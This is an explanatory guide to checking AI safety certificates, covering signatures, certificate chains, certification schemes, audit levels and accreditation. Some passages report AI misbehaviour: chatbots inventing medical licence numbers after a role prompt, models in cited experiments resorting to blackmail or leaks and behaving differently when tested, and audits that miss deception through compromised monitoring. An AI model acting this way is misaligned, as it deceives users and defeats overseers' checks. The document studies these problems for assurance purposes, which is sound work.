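# How Users Can Check an AI System's Safety Certificate at the Moment of Use

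## What a user has to check, and the tools for checking

A safety certificate for an AI system is an assessor's statement that a named system, or the organisation behind it, met a stated standard on a stated date. The issuer is the body that signs or publishes the statement. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for users, and it may or may not have built the model, the trained program that produces the answers. A relying party is anyone who bases a decision on the certificate. A deployer can replace the model behind a chat window in an afternoon without changing how the window looks, so a relying party has to check the certificate while using the system, and has to check more than the document itself.

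A hypothetical clinic has an AI assistant on its website. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant books appointments and separates urgent cases from routine ones (triage). The chat window has a green badge in the corner labeled "Certified Safe AI".

The badge by itself proves nothing, because anyone who can edit the page can add the image. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the online counselling service BetterHelp displayed a seal for compliance with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of health information. No government agency or other third party had reviewed its practices against HIPAA. The seal appeared near several others that third parties had provided, and customer service staff pointed people to it. Visitors could not have told by looking which seals were based on an outside assessment.

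### Five questions

A relying party who wants more than a picture has five things to settle:

1. What does the certificate cover?
2. Who issued it?
3. Is it genuine, and is it still valid?
4. Is the system now answering the one that the issuer assessed?
5. What should the relying party do with the result?

A bad answer to any one of the first four defeats the claim, however good the other three are.

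The first thing to check is what a certificate covers, because this is the easiest to overlook. Even if BetterHelp's HIPAA seal had been real, current and from the right office, a patient could not have learned from it whether the clinic's assistant gives sound triage advice, since HIPAA concerns the handling of health information.

The issuer matters because a seal can be authentic and still worthless. In guidance to health companies, the FTC described its case against Tested Green, which sold "green" seals and certifications. The agency alleged that the seals were not based on evidence of real environmental practices, and that Tested Green had therefore given other companies a means of deceiving consumers. If a customer had asked Tested Green whether it had issued a particular seal, the company might well have truthfully confirmed that it had.

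The user also has to check that the certificate is genuine, and asking the chatbot cannot establish this. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes conversations with role-playing and companion chatbots on five websites. Each chatbot gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked; one character, "Dr. Jenna", gave "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim a licence in the same circumstances. Kindroid, the company behind one of the five, said that its model generates plausible text to fit the role and cannot query the medical board's register. The month before, Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration had sued the company behind Character.AI after investigators found a character there with an invalid licence number. A model can generate a certificate number as easily as a licence number, so the user has to check the certificate through a channel that the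 chatbot's output cannot influence.

White's test also shows why the system answering has to match the system assessed. A character on Replika first replied that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it gave a false licence number. One instruction changed its behaviour, though the app and presumably the model stayed the same. An assessor who had tested only the first configuration could have written an accurate report about behaviour that the next user never saw. The clinic could similarly change its own assistant's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions the day after the assessment. It could also serve a different model under the advertised name, a practice known as model substitution.

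How a user should act on the result depends on the stakes. A patient rescheduling a routine check-up can accept a badge that nobody can verify, but one with chest pain should ring the emergency number regardless of the certificate.

### Identity, origin and safety

Words like "verified" and "authentic" cover several kinds of proof, and most of them have no bearing on safety.

One thing a user has to check is which company or person runs the service. Confirming this doesn't show that the AI system is safe, because a genuine clinic can still run a dangerous assistant.

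Another check concerns the model's origin. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes a "bill of materials" for AI systems, a machine-readable record of each component's name, version and supplier. Such a record could show that the clinic's assistant runs on a well-known developer's model, but not how that model behaves once the clinic has added its own instructions and connected it to the appointment book.

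A safety assessment is a finding that somebody tested a system, or examined an organisation, against a standard. Only this kind of proof is relevant to the badge's safety claim, and only for what the standard covers.

Labels on content, such as watermarks and signatures, can show where a picture or document came from. Biometric Update reported on a product that lets a reader verify the bytes of a document and trace them to a certificate issued to the person who signed it. A patient could use it to check that a referral letter came from her doctor, but not to check the chatbot that suggested the referral.

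### Who does the checking

The patient using the chat window has a phone and perhaps a minute to check the certificate. She can follow a link, compare a name or copy a code, but she is unlikely to do more.

A company that buys the assistant from a vendor can spend weeks checking it, consult lawyers and refuse the purchase. It also carries more of the responsibility. Information Age reported a CSIRO warning that a client who "simply trusts that a vendor has taken appropriate care" may remain accountable for the risks. The company can ask for the full assessment report, run its own tests and negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of model changes.

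*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses finer categories. It separates consumers, who use AI for personal purposes, from "AI users", such as a loan officer whose AI-assisted decision affects someone else, and from the organisations that procure the system. It also lists the people affected by such decisions. If a nurse at the clinic used the assistant behind the reception desk, the patient would belong to that last group and would never see the badge.

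A program can also be a relying party, such as an insurer's software agent that books through the clinic's assistant. It can verify a signature in milliseconds and repeat the check at every contact, but it needs data in a fixed format and a rule for what to do when the check fails. CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Credential* (RAI stands for responsible AI) allows "users or AI systems" to do the verifying. The proposal *IDs for AI Systems* would give agents checkable names that certificates could be attached to.

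### Hashes, signatures and chains of trust

Browsers already make this kind of check billions of times a day, whenever they open a secure website. Nearly every scheme for checking AI certificates uses the same few tools.

A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size, from one word to a model of several hundred gigabytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any part of the file gives a different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two parties can compare hashes instead of whole files.

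A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but leaves open who made it. Digital signatures fill that gap. The signer generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a message m, the signer computes its hash H(m) and combines it with the private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns yes or no. If someone alters a letter of m, the hash changes and the answer becomes no. Without the private key, nobody should be able to produce an s that passes. If the issuer of the clinic's safety certificate signed it this way, a patient's phone could confirm almost instantly that the holder of a particular key had signed exactly those words.

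The user also has to check whose key it is, because a forger can generate a key pair and publish the public half under a respected issuer's name. The usual remedy is a public-key certificate, which is different from a safety certificate. It is a small file in which a certificate authority (CA) links a public key to a name and signs the result.

Suppose the clinic's site is at clinic.example. Its web server asks a CA for a certificate and has to prove that it controls that name. Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* describes the most common method. The CA supplies a token, software on the server places a file containing it at a fixed address on the site, and the CA fetches the file. This check cannot use an encrypted connection, so the CA fetches the file from several points on the network at once, which makes tampering much harder, as Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* explains. If the file is there,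 the CA signs a certificate that links clinic.example to the server's public key.

The browser also has to check the CA's own key, which it does by following a chain of signatures. In one chain that Let's Encrypt lists, an intermediate key named YR1 signs the website's certificate, Root YR signs YR1's, and ISRG Root X1 signs Root YR's. The chain can stop there because X1 is in the browser's trust store, the list of root keys that comes with the browser or operating system. Root YR dates only from September 2025 and is not yet in the major trust stores, so for now it depends on the signature from X1, a key from 2015. Trust in the whole chain rests on the decision by the maker of the browser or operating system to put X1 on its list. For safety certificates, somebody would have to decide in the same way which assessors to list.

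When the patient opens the page, her browser and the clinic's server run a protocol called TLS, whose current specification is the IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026). The server sends its certificate and the intermediate certificates. The browser checks that the name matches the address, that the dates are current and that every signature is valid, up to a root certificate on its list.

An impostor could pass the checks so far, because a certificate is a public file and as easy to copy as a badge. The server therefore has to sign a hash of the messages the two sides have just exchanged, which include fresh random values. The signature proves that the server has the private key matching its certificate, according to *Certificate Verify*, from the documentation of siotls, a TLS implementation. An impostor doesn't have the key, and replaying an earlier signature fails because the random values have changed.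 A badge in a chat window has no equivalent step.

### What the secure connection proves

If every check succeeds, the patient's browser has verified that the machine at the other end holds the private key for clinic.example, and that a CA on the browser's list confirmed that the applicant controlled that domain before issuing the certificate. The connection also prevents others on the route from reading the messages or altering them without detection.

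Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, wrote on behalf of Let's Encrypt, whose parent organisation he ran, that a domain certificate carries no information about a website's reputation, real-world identity or safety. He explained that certificate authorities (CAs) could not easily do better because they have little ongoing view of a site's content, which can change much faster than they can issue or revoke certificates. Attackers can also choose the least strict CA. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019. Netcraft, a security company, had pointed out that this check was flawed because a fraudster is likely to install the certificate before uploading the phishing page. An assessor of AI systems would face all of these difficulties too, because deployers can change their systems after the assessment and can choose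 who assesses them.

Even the stricter web certificates only establish identity. For an Extended Validation certificate, the CA verifies the legal entity that controls the site, including its place of business and registration number. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) disclaim any assurance that this entity obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with.

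The patient's secure connection also ends at the clinic's server. This limit matters for AI in particular because her messages may then travel to a model on another company's machines, over a connection her browser cannot check.

The connection still helps a patient check a badge. If the issuer keeps a public register on its own website, the patient can type in the issuer's address instead of clicking the clinic's badge, and be confident that the page comes from the issuer's domain.

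### Early designs for AI systems

Two groups of designers have adapted these ideas to AI. Projects by IF's *Digital proof for AI* builds on the register. Each AI system or component gets a unique ID, which a user can enter in a lookup service to learn more about that system or component. The intended setting is similar to the clinic's. If something goes wrong when a clinician treats a patient with the help of an AI system, either of them can find accurate information about the system and seek redress. Projects by IF mentions several limitations, including that people with dyslexia may struggle to share a code they cannot copy and paste, and that attackers could use the service to find systems with a known defect. A more basic weakness is that any other system can display the same ID.

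CSIRO's design relies on signatures. In the first version, Lu and colleagues imagined a driver checking the "ethical credential" of a car's automated driving system on the centre console before setting off, and scanning her own credential to show that she could drive safely. In the later version, a trusted authority such as a government agency signs a claim about a system, a person or an organisation, and anyone who trusts the authority can check the signature. CSIRO warns that credentials may be forged, and that organisations may obtain one and then forget about it. Forging a signature would take the authority's private key, but inventing an authority with a plausible name and signing with its key would be far easier, which is why the list of accepted issuers matters so much. A companion design, CSIRO's *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, adds a shared platform where auditors could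 issue certificates and users could flag problems. The platform would be expensive and would rely on third parties who may not be trustworthy.

The signature check, as CSIRO describes it, covers the claim but not the machine that presents it. The clinic could obtain a credential for one model in March and serve another in April, and the patient's check would still pass. To detect the switch, she would need evidence from the running system, such as remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the software it has loaded.

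## What AI safety certificates cover

The clinic's badge reads "Certified Safe AI", which names neither a standard nor a system. If the clinic can produce the certificate behind the badge, the part to read first is the scope line, the sentence or two in which the assessor states what it examined. Three invented scope lines for the same assistant show how much depends on the wording:

- "The AI management system of Example Health Software Ltd, covering the development and support of scheduling products." An assessor could sign this after studying how the company runs its AI work, without ever opening the assistant.
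- "Example Booking Agent, release 4.2, with calendar and messaging tools." This covers one release with a particular set of tools. If the vendor has since shipped release 4.3, or connected the agent to patient records, nobody has assessed the result.
- "Example Booking Agent, for arranging outpatient appointments." This covers a product for one purpose, and triage is a different one.

A buyer should want more than a one-line record of certification. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents, described a fuller record to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The record in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* would list the system's exact configuration and permissions, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, the events that require a new assessment,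 the person responsible, and whether the approval is still valid.

### The organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

Scope lines that mention a "management system" usually refer to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to develop and run AI. The certifier assesses the management system, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains. The organisation itself decides what that system covers. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, tells clients to define their management system when they set the scope.

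According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, the certifier's auditors report on matters such as how well the management system achieves the organisation's policy and objectives, how involved senior management is, and whether internal audits and corrective action work. A vendor could do well on all of these while its assistant gave poor triage advice, at least until the vendor's own processes caught the fault. Sensiba, which certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, acknowledges that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba also sells audits of individual agents, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but its description fits what LRQA's auditors look for.

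According to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*, the certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits and a recertification audit at the end. The certifier can suspend or withdraw it if it finds serious or uncorrected failings during surveillance. A vendor could change models several times in those three years. The certificate gives a company buying the assistant some evidence that people at the vendor are responsible for noticing problems, but it is much less useful to a patient chatting with the assistant.

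### A vendor's agent: AIUC-1

AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, applies to a specific agent. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as booking an appointment. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification for such agents.

An accredited outside auditor examines the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first authorised auditor, describes the process. The parties first agree which agent is in scope. AIUC then looks for gaps and helps the vendor close them. Next, it attacks the agent with the kinds of input that have caused trouble in practice, including attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, the auditor carries out its full review. Schellman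 says the process usually takes four to eight weeks.

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from the maker of a customer-service agent. The standard's July 2026 release sets the same interval for tests of harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented facts and tool calls. If a vendor introduces a fault the day after a test, the next test could therefore be about three months away.

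The clinic's case shows why a reader needs the details of those tests. Requirement C011 calls for outside testing of whether the agent strays out of scope, such as by discussing politics or giving healthcare advice. If the vendor had described the assistant as a booking agent, a good result would mean that it reliably declines to give medical advice, but would be no evidence that its triage is sound. Requirement C012 adds tests for other dangers in the vendor's risk taxonomy, a list of possible harms graded by severity. A careful vendor would include missed emergencies, and the clinic should ask to see the list before buying.

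Certified agents can also differ from one another because some requirements are optional. Under C007, which AIUC describes as optional, the system flags high-risk outputs for human review. C009, also optional, gives users a way to pause or redirect the system. The clinic could not tell from a certificate alone whether a nurse ever sees the doubtful cases.

Vendors often advertise how much testing they have done. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. That is a serious effort, but the number of tests doesn't show how often the agents failed. A buyer needs the failure rate in the categories relevant to its use.

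Since June 2026, buyers have also been able to look for AIUC-1 certification in a public registry. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that runs the STAR Registry of cloud and AI providers' security controls, announced that companies already in the registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Adding the trustmark is voluntary and open only to companies with an existing entry, so a vendor with no trustmark may still hold the certificate. The trustmark doesn't identify which of a company's agents AIUC tested, so the clinic would still have to match the certificate's scope line to the product it was buying.

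*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is an outside assessment by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has followed several generations of compliance certificates. He thinks AIUC-1 still has to earn its credibility. He notes that it does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agents, tools and data flows to submit. The vendor also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

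Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being rated paid the rating agencies and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would directly affect AIUC. This argument holds to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself instead of passing them to another insurer. Even then, an insurer has reason to care about the harms its policy covers, which may not include the harm to a patient whose heart attack the assistant treated as indigestion.

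Zeltser nevertheless advises buyers to treat the audit report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. He suggests they ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests looking closely at the safety and society parts of the standard, where paperwork alone can satisfy some requirements. Under requirement F002, for instance, a vendor can "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. His assessment of the report seems fair, because repeated attacks on an agent are better evidence about its behaviour than a review of company policy, provided the clinic uses the same agent that was tested.

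### A product: the UL and Nemko marks

Two long-established product-testing companies offer marks for AI products. Both marks are voluntary and separate from CE marking, the conformity mark that EU law requires on many goods.

UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* describes assessments against UL 3115, the company's document for evaluating the safety of AI-based products. UL Solutions examines a specific product in light of its intended use and risks, including its robustness, data handling and human oversight, and offers a "UL AI Mark". The description gives no validity period or retesting interval, so a buyer has to ask for both. UL Solutions also sells a separate service that verifies marketing claims about data privacy, model transparency and whether an algorithm gives reproducible results. A vendor that has passed only this verification has evidence for those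 claims but should not present it as a safety certificate.

Fernández and Beck (2025), in *AI Trust Mark*, described Nemko's mark as an assessment of the processes around a product, such as risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. They said Nemko would initially leave out direct tests of the model, including tests for bias and performance. A product could therefore carry the mark even if Nemko had never measured its error rate. Nemko carries out a spot assessment after one year and a reassessment after two.

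The mark carries more information than most badges. A code such as "R1 dm mm" means that Nemko placed the product in its low-risk class and validated its data management and model monitoring. R3 means high-risk AI, which must meet more criteria. The numbers indicate the danger of the use, not the quality of the product, though readers may mistake them for grades. An R1 on the clinic's assistant would be a reason to ask whether Nemko knew about the triage.

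### The developer behind the model

The clinic's vendor probably did not build the underlying model, and its brochure might say that "independent experts" have audited the company that did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for such audits. "Frontier" means the most capable AI systems, those within a year of the state of the art. The paper argues for a larger auditing industry, and its many authors include a co-founder of AIUC and an employee of UL Solutions. Even so, it is unusually frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

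The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They depend mainly on the auditor's access and time. At the lowest level, auditors send inputs to the model, read the outputs and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, they see internal records, then the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and finally they check the hardware.

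| Level | Typical time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that only sophisticated methods bring out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
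| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
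| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and hardware checks as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with considerable uncertainty. They also called their cost figures very uncertain.

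An AAL-1 conclusion might be that auditors queried a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This could be accurate but of little use to the clinic. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistaking a finding about one part for a finding about the whole. For example, the auditors may have examined the developer's flagship model while the vendor uses a cheaper variant. Or the model may behave well in an ordinary chat but badly once the vendor connects it to an appointment book, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

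AIUC made a similar point about banks as buyers, telling the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. The same applies to the clinic if it has written its own instructions for a vendor's certified agent.

| Scheme | Object assessed | Who tests or audits | How often | Validity | What outsiders can see |
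|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Certification body | Yearly audit | Typically 3 years | Certificate; entry in the STAR Registry if the company adds one |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent and the controls around it | Accredited auditor for controls, AIUC for technical tests | Controls yearly, tests at least every 3 months | 12 months | The standard; trustmark in the STAR Registry if the company adds one |
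| UL AI Mark | A product for its intended use | UL Solutions | Ask UL Solutions | Ask UL Solutions | The mark |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | The processes around a product | Nemko | Spot assessment after 1 year | Reassessment after 2 years | The mark with its risk class and validated aspects |
| Frontier audit, as proposed | A developer's systems and, at higher levels, the whole company | Independent auditors | Depends on the level | Until a key assumption fails | A summary or redacted report |

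The last column has little in it for any row. Under AIUC-1, the vendor receives the audit report and test results (Sensiba, *AIUC-1 Certification Services*), so a buyer has to request them and a patient is unlikely to see them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers may learn little from even a technically rigorous evaluation if it is reported selectively or unclearly.

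### Changes after the assessment

The vendor can change an AI system by replacing the model's weights or rewriting its standing instructions (the system prompt). It can also give the model new tools, loosen the filters that block certain inputs and outputs, update the documents the system looks up while answering (the retrieval data), or change the rules that decide which of several models handles a message (the routing). Brundage and colleagues list most of these changes under "configuration drift" and warn that even modest ones, such as relaxing a filter's threshold, can materially alter the risk. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

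One might expect each scheme to publish a list of changes that void its certificate. None of the documents described here contains one.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would most likely remain valid after a vendor switches to a new model or system prompt, provided the vendor followed its own procedures, because the switch is not in itself a change to the management system. Certifiers generally require clients to report changes to the management system, then decide how to respond. Under AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate*, a general policy for certificates with a three-year term, the certifier reviews each reported change. Amtivo also asks clients to report serious incidents that involve a regulator, and may suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system has seriously failed to meet the requirements.

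AIUC-1 comes closer to the technology. Requirement E004 tells the vendor to define which changes need formal approval and to name a person who approves each. AIUC's advice to financial institutions has a longer list of "material changes", which it thinks should lead to a targeted reassessment. The two lists differ:

| Change | AIUC-1's approval rule (E004) | AIUC's advice to financial institutions |
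|---|---|---|
| Model or weights | Covers the choice of model | Covers model, version, fine-tuning and safety settings |
| System prompt | Covers material changes | Covered |
| Filters and guardrails | Covers adding or removing them | Covered |
| Tools | Not named | Covered |
| Retrieval data | Not named | Covered |
| Routing | Not named | Covered |

E004 also covers other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in performance on the vendor's evaluations. That threshold would be generous for triage. If an update lowered the share of urgent cases the assistant recognises from 95% to 87%, it would miss 130 out of 1,000 urgent patients instead of 50, and the shift would still be under 10%.

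More importantly, the person who approves the change works for the vendor. Under another requirement, C002, the vendor must test such changes internally before release, and AIUC's next quarterly tests may reveal a problem. But no requirement in the standard specifies a change that automatically cancels the certificate. A company buying the assistant can address this with a contract clause requiring the vendor to report any change on AIUC's longer list.

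The UL Solutions and Nemko documents list no disqualifying changes either, although both companies expect a manufacturer to manage its product over time. The clearest rule is a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that every audit finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically once an important condition no longer holds. At AAL-3, automated monitoring would detect material changes and downgrade the certification. At AAL-2, auditors would at least check that the deployed model is the one they examined, for example by comparing statistical patterns in its outputs.

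### What testing can establish

Suppose that the scope line is exact and that nothing has changed since the tests. How much the tests prove then depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour cannot support some of the claims that matter most. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

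1. Laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives, resists the early steps towards a loss of human control, and cannot contribute to a catastrophe beyond some limit.
2. Independent evaluators mostly get to see behaviour, that is, what the system does in tests. They rarely have access to its internal workings.
3. A model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
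4. Concealment is a realistic possibility. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals came into conflict with their situation. The models also distinguished tests from real use.
5. A clean test record therefore cannot verify that a hidden property is absent.

The evidence for the opening premise is a survey of 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments, of which Seth and Sankarapu checked only four against the primary text. For a safety certificate this hardly matters, since "Certified Safe AI" makes a sweeping claim whatever the law requires. The third premise carries most of the weight, and a little probability shows how much. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model has a hidden objective after it passes a test:

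odds after = odds before × P(pass | hidden objective) / P(pass | no hidden objective)

Assume that a model without a hidden objective always passes the test, and that an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that the model has one. If a model with a hidden objective would conceal it perfectly, it would always pass too, so a pass leaves the assessor's estimate at 10%. If the test would expose the objective 60% of the time, such a model would pass only 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate to about 4%.

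This is the basis of the best reply, which Seth and Sankarapu raise themselves. Good behavioural tests, combined with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), can put useful bounds on a risk without eliminating it. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept this kind of evidence. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft and medical devices fail in comparatively well-understood ways and operate within limits set by physics or chemistry, while frontier AI has no such limits yet. In the example, the 60% figure is hard to estimate. Testers could build models with known hidden objectives and count how many they catch, but they would have to assume that the real model is no better at hiding than the test models. The reply still gives a reason to keep testing, but it does not justify a very precise estimate of the remaining risk.

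The deployer can also put controls around the model that limit the damage whatever its hidden objectives are. The clinic, for example, could have a separate program scan every message for mentions of chest pain and display the emergency number without using the model. An assessor can test that program in the ordinary way. Seth and Sankarapu accept this approach as a complement to theirs, since it limits the risk only while the controls work.

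Seth and Sankarapu would also like evaluators to look inside models, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, most alarms would be false, with about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 responses. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that a probe may give consistent results without measuring the property that matters for safety, so they want its results to agree with two other kinds of internal evidence. They think that probes and smaller experiments on internal components are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of internal checks remains out of reach for models above about 400 billion.

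Behavioural testing is still useful to the patient. Seth and Sankarapu consider it sufficient to show that a system has a capability and to measure bias or robustness within stated bounds. Much of what she needs to know is of this kind, such as how often the assistant recognises the signs of a stroke, or whether it does worse when a patient writes in poor English.

The form they propose for a claim would also improve most scope lines. Such a claim states that a model reliably does a specific thing in a specific context, and outside assessors must be able to check that behavior on their own test cases. The clinic's version might read, "Release 4.2, with the clinic's instructions of 1 November, gave the emergency number to adults reporting chest pain in at least 99 of 100 test conversations in English."

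## Checking who issued the certificate

A claim as exact as that still costs nothing to write. The clinic's vendor could print it on its own letterhead, or buy it from a firm that has never opened the assistant. Once a reader knows what the certificate covers, the next thing to find out is who stands behind it. That takes four steps:

1. Find the issuer's legal name on the certificate, then find its website independently, through a search engine or an official company register. A link in the badge leads wherever the seller wants it to.
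2. Find out who accredited the issuer for this kind of certificate, and confirm it on the accreditor's own website.
3. Look the certificate up in a register that the seller does not control.
4. Compare the entry with the system in use: the company's name, the product and release, the purpose and the dates.

Suppose the vendor sends the clinic a PDF from Example Assurance Ltd. The clinic's manager finds the certifier, its accreditor and an entry for the certificate in a public register. Finding the entry is not enough, because the listed scope is "scheduling products", which leaves out triage, and the expiry date has passed.

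The patient will seldom get past the first step, because "Certified Safe AI" names no issuer for her to search for.

### Accreditation

Accreditation is an outside body's finding that a certifier is competent to issue a particular kind of certificate. Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. These bodies send assessors to visit the certifier, read a sample of its files and watch its auditors at work. For management-system certificates, the assessors apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers matters such as impartiality, auditors' competence and complaints. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a certificate described as "issued by ISO" is either wrongly described or fake.

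The accreditation bodies also assess one another, under a recognition arrangement that the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) set up. The certifier vouches for the vendor, the accreditor vouches for the certifier, and the other accreditors vouch for that accreditor. This is much like the browser's chain of signatures, but the browser checks its chain automatically, while somebody at the clinic has to check this one by hand.

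The online database IAF CertSearch makes it easier to check who issued a certificate. A user searches by company name or certificate number, and a match shows the standard, the certifier, the accreditation body and whether the certificate is still valid. It is the natural place to look up a vendor's accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The database covers management systems, so it can't be used to check an AIUC-1 certificate or a product mark. A missing entry doesn't prove fraud, because the certifiers supply the data and may send it late, or the vendor may hold its certificate under a parent company's name. If an entry is missing, the clinic should ask the certifier or the accreditor directly.

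Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a firm accredited to certify quality management can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that no accreditor oversees. The accreditor's website lists the standards each certifier is accredited for. An accreditor examines how the certifier works in general and has probably never looked at the clinic's vendor.

Outside this system, the word "accredited" can mean much less. The owner of a certification scheme may call auditors "accredited" when it has approved them itself. That can be sensible, but the owner is then the only party vouching for the auditors, so the clinic has to decide whether to trust the owner.

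### A registry of one's own

Anyone can set up a website that sells AI safety certificates. The seller needs a domain name with words like "global" and "institute" in it, a certificate template and a searchable database of customers. The database makes the site persuasive. A careful buyer who types in the certificate number will find the certificate, over a secure connection, on a site the AI vendor doesn't control, but will learn only that the vendor paid for it. The seller can also set up a second website for an "accreditation board" that accredits the first.

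Several signs give such a site away:

- The accreditor does not belong to the international recognition arrangement, or has the same address or owners as the certifier.
- The site gives a price and a delivery time but no criteria that an applicant could fail.
- Register entries show a company name and a logo, with no scope, release or date of assessment.
- The register has never contained a suspended or withdrawn certificate.
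- The site names no auditors and has no procedure for complaints.
- It advertises approval from bodies that do not give any, such as ISO.

An honest new scheme may show one or two of these signs, because standards for AI agents are recent and few accreditors have worked with them. A site that shows most of them is selling badge images without assessing the systems that display them.

### What the new state laws let a user look up

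A government register would be harder to imitate. In 2026, three American states passed laws on outside assessment of AI, but none of these laws creates a public list of AI systems that have passed a safety assessment.

| Law | What a user could look up | What it concerns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state's criteria for designating assessors | The auditor | By 1 January 2028 |
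| California AB 1405 | Each registered auditor's number, contact details, qualifications and methods | The auditor | From 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A summary and redacted copy of each large developer's yearly audit | The developer of the underlying model | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing | A study of whether to have a framework | Report due 1 November 2026 |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both of that state's laws on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide what an auditor must show to become an "independent verification organization", or IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The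 agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report.

SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO. It also requires the agency to post a prominent statement that publishing the criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model. If the clinic's badge ever reads "Approved under California's AI safety law", the claim will be false no matter who assessed the assistant.

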